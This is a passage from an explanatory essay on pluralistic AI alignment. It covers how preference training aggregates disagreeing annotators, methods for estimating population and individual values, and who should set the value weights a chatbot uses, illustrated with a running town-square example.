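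Averaging and max-min both assume that a point is worth the same to everyone. If B's members gained and lost just 8 per cent more from each plan than their scores suggest, the average would favour the patrols. Survey answers can't easily rule that out. A vote avoids the problem only by ignoring how much each person cares.

### The voting rule inside preference training

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied preference training in which annotators disagree and the scoring program has no record of who made each judgement. They proved that the resulting reward scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that annotators compare every pair of answers equally often.

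The Borda count gives the same result as a majority vote when there are two answers, but with more than two, the result can depend on which other answers the annotators see. Suppose the townspeople compare three recommendations: the hostel, patrols with restoration of the square, and patrols alone. Patrols alone score 5 on benevolence, 6 on security and 3 on tradition. Members of A rank patrols alone last, and members of B rank them below patrols with restoration and above the hostel.

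| Recommendation | Preferred to the hostel | Preferred to patrols and restoration | Preferred to patrols alone | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostel | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Patrols and restoration | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Patrols alone | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The hostel beats each rival by 60 to 40 and has the highest average score. But the patrols with restoration have the highest Borda count, because everybody prefers them to an inferior version of the same plan. A model trained on these judgements would learn to recommend the patrols. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that preference training can rank answers in the wrong order even when the majority prefers the answer with the higher average benefit in every pair. An engineer could therefore change whose priorities prevail by adding a few weak variants of one answer to the comparisons, even if nobody changed their mind.

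Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American pupils apply to college, most of them from well-off families. Most users say they don't want to read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Suppose that 80 per cent of users are well off, and that reading about the grant is a loss of 1 point for each of them and a gain of 20 points for each of the others. Including it would raise the average benefit by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points, but the chatbot would learn to leave it out because most users prefer that.

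Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a better program can't always fix this, because comparisons alone don't always contain enough information to recover the average benefit. They also doubt that strong preferences should always count for more, since serving the people with the most extreme ones could be dangerous. The problem disappears if disagreement is only noise that scatters judgements of every answer in the same way, but the difference between A and B pushes each group towards a particular plan.

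Their own method has the program estimate a spread of scores for each answer, so that developers can tell from a wide spread that people disagree. They tried it on judgements of chatbot answers, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. When they trained on either half alone, the answers accounted for at least 77 per cent of the variation in estimated scores. When they combined the halves without labelling which was which, the figure fell to 53 per cent. The program had therefore detected the conflict, though developers would still have to decide what to do about it.

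### Training for the worse-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) built max-min into preference training. They first showed how badly a single scoring program can serve a minority. They simulated two groups of annotators with conflicting tastes, trained one program on everyone's judgements, and tested how often it predicted each group's choices.

| Larger group to smaller | Accuracy for the larger group | Accuracy for the smaller group |
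|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

Once one group outnumbered the other by two to one, the program predicted the smaller group's choices no better than a coin toss. Chakraborty and colleagues also proved that a model trained this way must fall short of what would suit a group best. The lower limit on that shortfall rises as the group gets smaller or its preferences become more distinctive.

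To fix this, they give each group its own scoring program. The algorithm doesn't require labels showing which group each annotator belongs to. It assigns each annotator to the program that best predicts their choices, retrains each program on its annotators' judgements, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It then trains the language model in small steps, at each step finding the group with the lowest score and adjusting the model to raise that score.

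In one test, GPT-4 judged answers from each group's point of view. It chose the max-min model's answers over the untrained model's 57.5 per cent of the time for one group and 60 per cent for the other. With ordinary training on a ten-to-one mixture, the figures were 55 per cent for the larger group and 45 per cent for the smaller, so protecting the minority did not make the result worse for the majority. This may not generalise, because GPT-4 also played the annotators, whose preferences the researchers had assigned, and real groups overlap far more. In another experiment, one group wanted cheerful film reviews and the other wanted short ones. A single review can satisfy both groups, but the town can't afford both plans, so one group will not get what it wants.

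Unlike a council, a chatbot can vary its answers. If it recommended the hostel to one resident in twelve and the patrols to the rest, both groups would average 5.29, slightly better than the 5.25 that A gets from the patrols alone. Max-min training looks for mixtures of this kind.

Later research covers both the voting rule and the remedy. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, compares the best average benefit any model could deliver with what each training method delivers in the worst case. They found that standard preference training can do at least about twice as badly as Nash learning, which seeks a model whose answers people prefer to any rival's at least half the time. If training also keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, as is usual, the standard method's worst case can become far worse, depending on which pairs of answers annotators compare.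 In the town, Nash learning would recommend the hostel, however many versions of the patrols the annotators had seen. The paper's worst-case results don't show how often ordinary training goes wrong, and they concern only the average benefit across people. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies the same question for separate groups.

*APPA* (2026) objects that max-min training learns only from the worst-off group at each step and so misses what it could learn from the others. Its method gives every group a weight that it keeps adjusting, and it reports better results for both the average and the worst-off group. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) addresses an earlier step, when developers decide whose judgements to collect. It reserves scarce human feedback for preferences that the model captures badly and uses AI-generated judgements for the rest.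 *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that parts of this work exist only as preprints and are not yet settled practice.

### Estimating what a population thinks

Methods that reproduce a population's answers leave the choice of a rule to whoever uses the estimate. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works and sorted them by what a model should do with disagreement and by whose judgements define success. Those judgements may be those of a whole population, a country or region, or a smaller group. Only 29 works were specific enough on both points to classify. Some had more than one aim or reference group, which gave 38 entries, of which 18 concerned matching a distribution, 16 steering and 4 presenting a range of views. All four entries on presenting a range used a whole population as the standard, so the review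 found no test of whether a model covers the views that a smaller group, such as manual workers, considers defensible.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, tried to estimate how a country would answer a question that nobody has asked there. Their method always divides people by age and gender, and uses a language model to choose whether to include education, religion or ethnicity. It forms every combination of these traits and weights each one using public statistics. If 30 per cent of a country's people are graduates and 20 per cent are over 65, graduates over 65 get a weight of 0.30 × 0.20 = 6 per cent, which is too high wherever older people had less chance to study. The method then removes implausible combinations, and a model writes a persona for each remaining group and several outlooks that such a person might have. The model answers the question from each outlook,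 and the method averages the answers within each group and then across groups.

The researchers tested four fairly small open models on 2,088 survey questions in 131 countries. They measured error by Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions match and grows as they diverge. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the error was 0.391 when it answered for the country, 0.355 with an earlier method that averages several specialised models, and 0.268 with the new method. The improvement is clear, but the remaining error is large. On a yes-or-no question, a distance of 0.27 (with base-2 logarithms) is the difference between a 50–50 split and an 80–20 split.

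The estimates were slightly better when every group counted equally than when larger groups counted for more (0.268 against 0.275). Wu and colleagues found that the models made larger errors about larger groups, so equal weights happened to reduce the effect of those errors. They don't recommend equal weights as a general rule. Wu and Bodhwani point out that, under equal weights, splitting one perspective into two gives it more influence even though nobody's opinion has changed.

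An accurate national estimate can also hide errors about individual groups that cancel out. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups, in which 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other choose an option. A model that swaps these figures will still estimate the national figure correctly, at 50 per cent. Wu and colleagues checked for this by reconstructing the real answers of 79 per cent of their groups from survey records. The average error within groups was 0.267 when the model used more than one outlook per group and 0.381 when it used only one, so even a method built on demographic groups needed to allow for considerable disagreement within them.

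Where survey answers exist, developers can train a model on them directly. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, used 1,506 questions from American opinion polls to train a very small model to assign each option a probability equal to the share of respondents who chose it. On questions held back from training, the average distance between the model's answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Part of that gain came from correcting overconfidence, since adjusting how sharply the untrained model favoured its top choice, by the same amount for every question, reduced the distance to 0.17.

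Training on one topic helped with another only when opinions on the two were related. When Jo trained the model on answers from the game show Family Feud instead, it lost some of its ability to write creatively. Having real survey answers doesn't guarantee a better estimate either. Wu and colleagues compared their personas with an earlier method that trains on such answers. The earlier method did much better than the personas with one of the four models (0.217 against 0.292) but worse with the other three.

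### One person's priorities

Most of these methods reproduce opinions, but Poole and Jahanbakhsh worked with individual people's priorities. Their users filled in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, which covers his nineteen narrower values. When a user asks for advice, a program rates each value's relevance to the question as 0, 0.5 or 1 and multiplies that rating by the user's centred score for that value. The example below uses invented scores for some of the values to show how this might work for a woman who asks whether to move home to look after her father.

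| Value | Her centred score | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | +0.8 | 1 | +0.8 |
| Benevolence | +0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Tradition | +0.6 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Hedonism | +1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-direction | −0.6 | 1 | −0.6 |

The method picks the two values with the highest products, security and benevolence, and has the model reason from them. It also has the model play down self-direction, which is relevant to the question but not very important to her. Hedonism has her highest score, but the method leaves it out because it has no bearing on the decision.

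Poole and Jahanbakhsh created 1,501 dilemmas. They used some to develop the method and tested it on others they had held back, with 152 value profiles from a survey of 959 Americans. They measured how closely the order of values in a reply matched the order in the user's profile, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| What the model had to go on | Match with the user's priorities |
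|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 |
| The full value profile | 0.29 |
| The most relevant values only | 0.37 |
| The most relevant values, plus extra training for each value | 0.52 |

Choosing the relevant values helped more than supplying the whole profile, according to a language model that judged which values each reply expressed. Human readers noticed less of a difference. Their ratings of how strongly the chosen values came through rose only from 4.44 for ordinary replies to 4.62 for replies based on the most relevant values, on a six-point scale. The extra training also made the arguments somewhat weaker, with human ratings of their logic falling from 4.04 to 3.88 out of 5. The method worked least well for people who care most about power and achievement, perhaps because the models' ordinary training favours caution and concern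 for others.

### Are strata the right unit?

In that experiment, demographic labels made almost no difference (0.133 against 0.131 with no information). The labels did not include education, income or occupation, so the experiment did not directly test class. But the surveys of moral concerns give little reason to expect that those labels would work better. The correlation between education and concern for authority was −0.09, which means education accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation between people. If both traits follow a normal curve, someone who guesses that a person with above-average schooling cares less than average about authority will be right 53 per cent of the time. A chatbot that gave graduates advice with less emphasis on authority on this basis would misjudge nearly half of them.

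A model might also invent differences between groups. Wu and Bodhwani argue that a faithful model must preserve agreement as well as disagreement, and that inventing a gap between similar groups amplifies a stereotype. Most social groups rank their values in much the same order, so a model that noticeably changed its advice for each of them would usually be wrong.

Group data are far more useful for estimating what a population thinks than for predicting what one person thinks. In the invented country, graduates average −0.4 on tradition, everyone else averages +0.2, and 30 per cent of people are graduates, so the national average is 0.02. If 80 per cent of a developer's annotators are graduates, the annotators' average will be 0.8 × −0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = −0.28. The developer can correct this error by weighting graduates and non-graduates by their real shares of the population, but only with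 a record of which annotators are graduates. The correction works even if schooling is a poor predictor of any one annotator's values, because averaging removes individual differences but not the gap between the groups.

Developers also need separate data for each group to notice neglect. With the ten-to-one mixture, the scoring program that Chakraborty and colleagues tested was correct on only 42 per cent of the smaller group's choices. Nobody could have learned this from its overall accuracy, which was 57 per cent.

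How the groups are drawn matters a great deal, though. Suppose the council applies max-min to the same residents, with the same values, but divides the town differently. Half of the residents are graduates, and 70 per cent of graduates belong to A, compared with 50 per cent of non-graduates. Young and old residents are equally likely to belong to A.

| Groups | Lowest group score for the hostel | Lowest group score for the patrols | Choice |
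|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4.65 | 5.25 | Patrols |
| Graduates and others | 5.20 | 5.28 | Patrols |
| Young and old | 5.31 | 5.29 | Hostel |

Dividing the town by age hides B's members because they are a minority in both age groups. Dividing it by education protects them only because they are somewhat more common among people without degrees. A max-min rule applied to strata therefore does little for people with unusual priorities who are spread across all the strata. Grouping people by their judgements, as the max-min algorithm does, handles this better, and it fits the finding that Europeans' value types cut across countries and levels of schooling. But Wu and Bodhwani warn that a cluster which predicts judgements well need not correspond to any community outside the data. A council would also find it harder to invite a cluster's members to a meeting than to invite graduates or pensioners,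 because the members may not know they belong to it.

Using finer groups also has a drawback, because the estimates for each group become less precise. Dividing a survey of 1,000 people by six age bands, two genders, four levels of education and five religions produces 240 groups, with about four people in each. The standard error of a percentage based on four people can be as high as 25 points, compared with 1.6 points for the whole sample. Analysts can make these estimates more stable by using data from similar groups, as long as they state their assumptions.

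When an AI system advises one person, her own statement of her priorities is a much better guide than her social stratum, but collecting it has risks. Poole and Jahanbakhsh regard a value profile as sensitive personal data and think users should be able to withdraw consent to its use. They also expect advice that fits a person's values to be more persuasive, which would help a salesman or a political campaigner as much as an honest adviser. Many requests can be answered with much less information. The college chatbot could ask a pupil whether she is worried about fees before deciding whether to mention the grant, without guessing her parents' income or finding out how she ranks nineteen values.

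## Who should settle the weights an AI system uses?

A developer who has the college chatbot ask about fees has judged that helping poorer pupils is worth a question most users would rather skip. Neither the pupils nor their parents made that judgement. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that nobody can settle such matters by finding the true moral theory and programming it into machines. Even someone who had found it could not convince everyone else by evidence and argument, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value. Building the theory into a powerful technology anyway could be a form of domination. Gabriel proposed instead to look for a fair way to choose principles, which people could accept while still disagreeing about morality.

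Gabriel considered three ways to choose principles for AI. Developers could look for principles that people already endorse for different reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Gabriel thought human rights were a promising candidate. Developers could also ask what principles people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, or people could discuss the principles and vote on them.

None of these approaches settles the dispute about the town square by itself. The hostel and the patrols both respect human rights, and Gabriel notes that the most widely accepted rights rule out some acts but do not determine which goals should come first. A resident behind the veil, unsure whether she would need a bed in the hostel or live next door to it, might put more weight on benevolence, but she would not know how much more. A vote would produce a decision, though the result can depend on the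 rule for counting votes.

Gabriel also wrote that a good process should give nobody an arbitrary advantage, include everyone willing to cooperate, and produce detailed guidance with few gaps. The principles it produces should last, but the process should also be able to deal with moral errors that most people share.

### Developers, governments, the public and users

The case for leaving the weights to developers is mostly practical. Developers can see how a rule works across a huge number of conversations and change it quickly when it fails. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's process for revising parts of it based on experience and public feedback. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate written principles more easily than the choices of anonymous annotators. Customers who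 dislike a company's priorities can also switch to a competitor.

An AI system affects people who are not its customers. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, borrows the economist's term "principal" for a person on whose behalf an agent acts. He argues that every AI system has several principals, so any claim that it is aligned must specify with whom. A chatbot that advises a council about the town square might suit the company that sells it and the officials who use it, but work badly for a man who sleeps in a doorway there. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, similarly ask for principles that the people affected by these systems widely endorse.

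An elected government can claim to act for the man in the doorway as well as the customers, because he has a vote too. Gabriel points out that a vote can give principles a legitimacy that a good argument alone can't, because people have actually endorsed them. But he denies that whoever governs a territory may decide how AI is used there, because oppressive practices can have wide support. Elections are also an imprecise way to set weights, since a voter who chooses a party for its hospital policy tells it nothing about how much weight a chatbot should give to tradition.

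A representative sample of the public can concentrate on the one question of which weights an AI system should use, and it can include people who never use a chatbot. Unlike politicians and companies, its members don't need to win the next election or sell anything. It is hard to choose them well and to turn what they say into rules.

When an AI system gives private advice, the user has the strongest claim to set the weights. A woman deciding whether to move home to look after her father has little reason to adopt her neighbours' weights. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) favours letting people customise its models and explore ideas freely, within limits meant to prevent real harm. But a shared decision, such as what to do with the town square, can't follow each resident's own weights.

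### A constitution from a thousand Americans

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the best documented public consultation on how a chatbot should behave. The researchers, from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, recruited 1,002 American adults to represent the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on proposed rules and contributed 1,127 statements of their own. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, leaving 275. They then trained what they believe was the first language model to learn from principles written by the public.

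A program then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. The researchers scored each rule by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other, which gives 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if either group unanimously rejects it. They kept the highest-scoring rules until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in the constitution Anthropic used for its Claude models. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a rule equally popular in both groups needed support from about 85 per cent of each.

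The method is good at finding common ground, but it tends to discard differences in how much weight people give each value. Suppose the town used it to write rules for the council's chatbot and got the percentages below, which are invented.

| Proposed rule | A agrees | B agrees | Product | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care about people in need | 98% | 97% | 0.95 | Yes |
| Care about safety | 96% | 98% | 0.94 | Yes |
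| Give people in need more weight than safety | 92% | 85% | 0.78 | Yes |
| Give people in need twice the weight of safety | 70% | 20% | 0.14 | No |

The surviving rules state the values both groups share and how both rank them. Group A gives benevolence 2.4 times the weight of security, while B gives it only 1.1 times, so most of B rejects the last rule. But the choice between the hostel and the patrols depends on how much more weight benevolence gets than security. A chatbot trained on the surviving rules would still need weights, which would probably come from the rest of its training, which the developer controls.

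Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not weight the principles, although some probably matter more to people than others, and that they left trade-offs between conflicting principles to the model. Asking the public to settle every trade-off would have been impractical, since 95 ideas can conflict in 4,465 pairs. The researchers suggest having participants judge particular cases as well, because people can agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it, as Prothro and Grigg's voters did.

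Gabriel discusses the same weakness in ethics codes for AI. A review of 84 documents found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed over what these principles meant and how to apply them. The largest share of the documents came from companies. LaCroix thinks some loss of detail is unavoidable, because values everyone shares must be so abstract that they give a system little guidance.

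Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. The two documents shared about half their concepts, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine dimensions of a test of social stereotypes. The two models scored about the same in language (72.3 and 72.4 per cent) and mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 per cent).

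The model trained on the public's constitution matched the opinions of every American political group 2 to 3 percentage points less well than the other model did, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. Participants had asked for impartiality, so they may have wanted this. If so, a developer who trained a model to copy people's survey answers would be ignoring their views about how a chatbot should behave.

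The experiment shows that a constitution can change a model, but not that the model follows any particular rule in it. Huang and colleagues did not measure this directly, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated it. The weights an assistant gives to different values are among the finer points of its behaviour, and *C3AI* also cites evidence that specific principles do more to steer those finer points, although a few general principles can make an assistant relatively harmless.

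### Changing the rules and drafting common statements

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the company surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave and compared their views with the Model Spec, the rules it had already written. Respondents largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed it in response to some of the disagreements. In the company's earlier pilot studies, about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules.

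LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) puts the agreement at 80 per cent and reports that participants came from more than 50 countries and varied in age, gender, education and use of AI. According to Longterm Wiki, OpenAI turned disagreements into proposals, adopted some, deferred others, and set the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. Disagreement could therefore change the rules, whereas the method in the American experiment filtered it out. But OpenAI both wrote the original document and decided which objections to accept.

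An average of 80 per cent could also hide large gaps between social groups. OpenAI released the data, so other researchers may be able to look for such gaps. However, a thousand people from 50 countries is an average of about 20 per country, far too few to compare cleaners with managers within one society.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes experiments in which more than 5,000 people in Britain worked in small groups to find common positions on political questions. Group members wrote down their opinions, and an AI system called the Habermas Machine drafted a statement meant to win the whole group's support. The members criticised the draft and the system revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those written by human mediators, and the groups became less divided. The results held up in a virtual citizens' assembly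 that was demographically representative of the British population.

A written statement can record a disagreement over weights. For instance, residents could declare that they all want a hostel but that many would give it up if crime rose noticeably. But a system that looks for wide support may favour vague wording, and the groups may have been less divided partly because the statements left the hard trade-offs open. The experiments also produced statements for people to read, not rules for training a chatbot, so they don't show how such a statement would change a chatbot's advice.

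### Who is missing from the sample

Huang and colleagues screened out people who were not at all familiar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, citing a March 2023 poll in which 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. The poll is weak support for that assumption, since the other 42 per cent had not. People with little schooling may well be overrepresented among those who knew nothing about the technology, and the researchers had matched the sample to the population by income but not by education. In European surveys, too, the least educated are among the people most likely to skip questions about values.

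Removing badly phrased statements could also have reduced the influence of people with little schooling, although the researchers rewrote statements when they could. They did not break down the results by social group, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for particular groups. Their analysis therefore can't show whether the final constitution suited working-class participants as well as middle-class ones.

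Organisers could reduce these problems by paying participants, explaining the technology first and recruiting by education and occupation. Weighting each group by its share of the population would help only if the participants resemble the people in their group who stay away. Even an imperfect sample may be better than leaving the decision to a developer's staff, because a thousand adults from across the income scale are likely to differ from one another far more than the employees who write a company's rules do.

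Small groups can lose out even when they take part. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that collective constitutional AI involves a kind of majority rule. Multiplying support across groups partly answers this, because one group can't outvote the other. But it protects only the groups the program finds, and the smaller of the two in the American experiment contained about 35 per cent of the participants. Suppose 5 per cent of all participants belong to a small church, and they are all in that smaller group and all reject a rule that everyone else accepts. They make up 14 per cent of the group, so the rule scores 0.86 and passes easily.

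If every small group had a veto, few rules would remain. Rights that no consultation can override would protect the church's members better. Elected governments have the strongest claim here, because a legislature can write such rights into law and courts can enforce them against both developers and majorities. These rights would limit what a small group could lose, though they would leave most questions of weight unsettled.

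### Rules that outlast the values behind them

A consultation records what people value at one point in time. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, since earlier generations accepted serious injustices. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study what might happen when values need to change but AI assistants keep drawing people back to their old ones.

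In the simplest version, one person has a personal assistant that keeps a record of her values. As circumstances change, so do the values that would serve her best. At each step, she moves a fraction *w* of the way towards those values and a fraction *α* of the way towards the assistant's record. The assistant updates its record by moving it a fraction *λ* of the way towards her current values. If circumstances change at a constant rate, she ends up behind them by

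(1/*w*)(1 + *α*/*λ*) steps.

With *w* at 0.05, she is 20 steps behind without an assistant and 40 steps behind with one, if *α* and *λ* are both at 0.1, their default in the simulations. If the assistant updates its record half as fast, she is 60 steps behind.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that assistants pull people towards their past values. Tomašev and colleagues chose the strength of that pull for their simulations. They cite an experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. This makes some influence plausible, but a language model can also move someone towards an opinion she has never held. They acknowledge that their simulations treat every change in circumstances as one people should adapt to. If a society were abandoning human rights, an assistant that kept people attached to their old values might do some good.

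In the model, a developer's fixed constitution creates a different risk by making groups more alike. Suppose that circumstances favour a value of +1 for one group and −1 for another, and that the constitution sits at 0. If *w* is 0.05, *α* is 0.1 and the assistant follows the user and the constitution equally, the two groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5. Each group moves halfway towards the constitution, even if its members never meet anyone from the other group.

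Developers can revise their rules by consulting the public again, and OpenAI describes the Model Spec as an evolving document. But if people have used an assistant for years, their answers may partly reflect the rules it already follows. In one extension of the model, institutions follow the population's average values, and the assistants' influence then slows change in the institutions too. Later consultations should therefore include people who rarely use AI. The American experiment screened out some of them.

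Rules that leave more to judgement may need fewer revisions. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, as Tomašev and colleagues quote it, says that judgement can "weigh competing considerations in ways that static rules cannot", but it also says that rules are more predictable and easier to evaluate. A model's judgement still gives some values more weight than others, and the public can't find those weights by reading the constitution.

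### Choice within common limits

Letting users set their own weights avoids some of these problems, but it works less well when a decision affects other people. If an employer used a chatbot to choose between job applicants, the applicants would bear the consequences of the employer's priorities. Personal assistants could also make collective decisions harder. If each resident's assistant argued from that resident's weights, members of A and B might hear fewer reasons that the other group could accept.

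Common limits and shared information can reduce that risk, but somebody has to set the limits. Somebody also has to choose the default weights for users who express no preference, and those weights will stay in place for anyone who never changes them. Users' choices also don't always reflect what would serve them well. Gabriel warns that an AI system that follows adaptive preferences could reinforce discrimination. For example, a pupil who assumes that expensive colleges are not for people like her might tell the chatbot to leave them out, and never learn that a grant would have covered the fees.

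These arguments favour dividing the decisions. Legislatures are best placed to set limits that protect people from serious harm. A representative sample of the public could choose the defaults for the most important conflicts between values, and users could change those defaults where they alone bear the consequences. No consultation could cover every conflict, so developers would still have to fill many gaps, but they could publish how they had done so.

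LaCroix argues that even a fair procedure can't guarantee the outcome people agreed on, because a developer may translate their decision badly and outsiders may be unable to check the result. He therefore wants audits and ways for affected people to contest decisions, as well as consultation. If the council announced that its chatbot gave benevolence a weight of 0.52, residents could test the claim by asking the chatbot about hostels that helped more or fewer people and noting when its recommendation switched from the hostel to the patrols.
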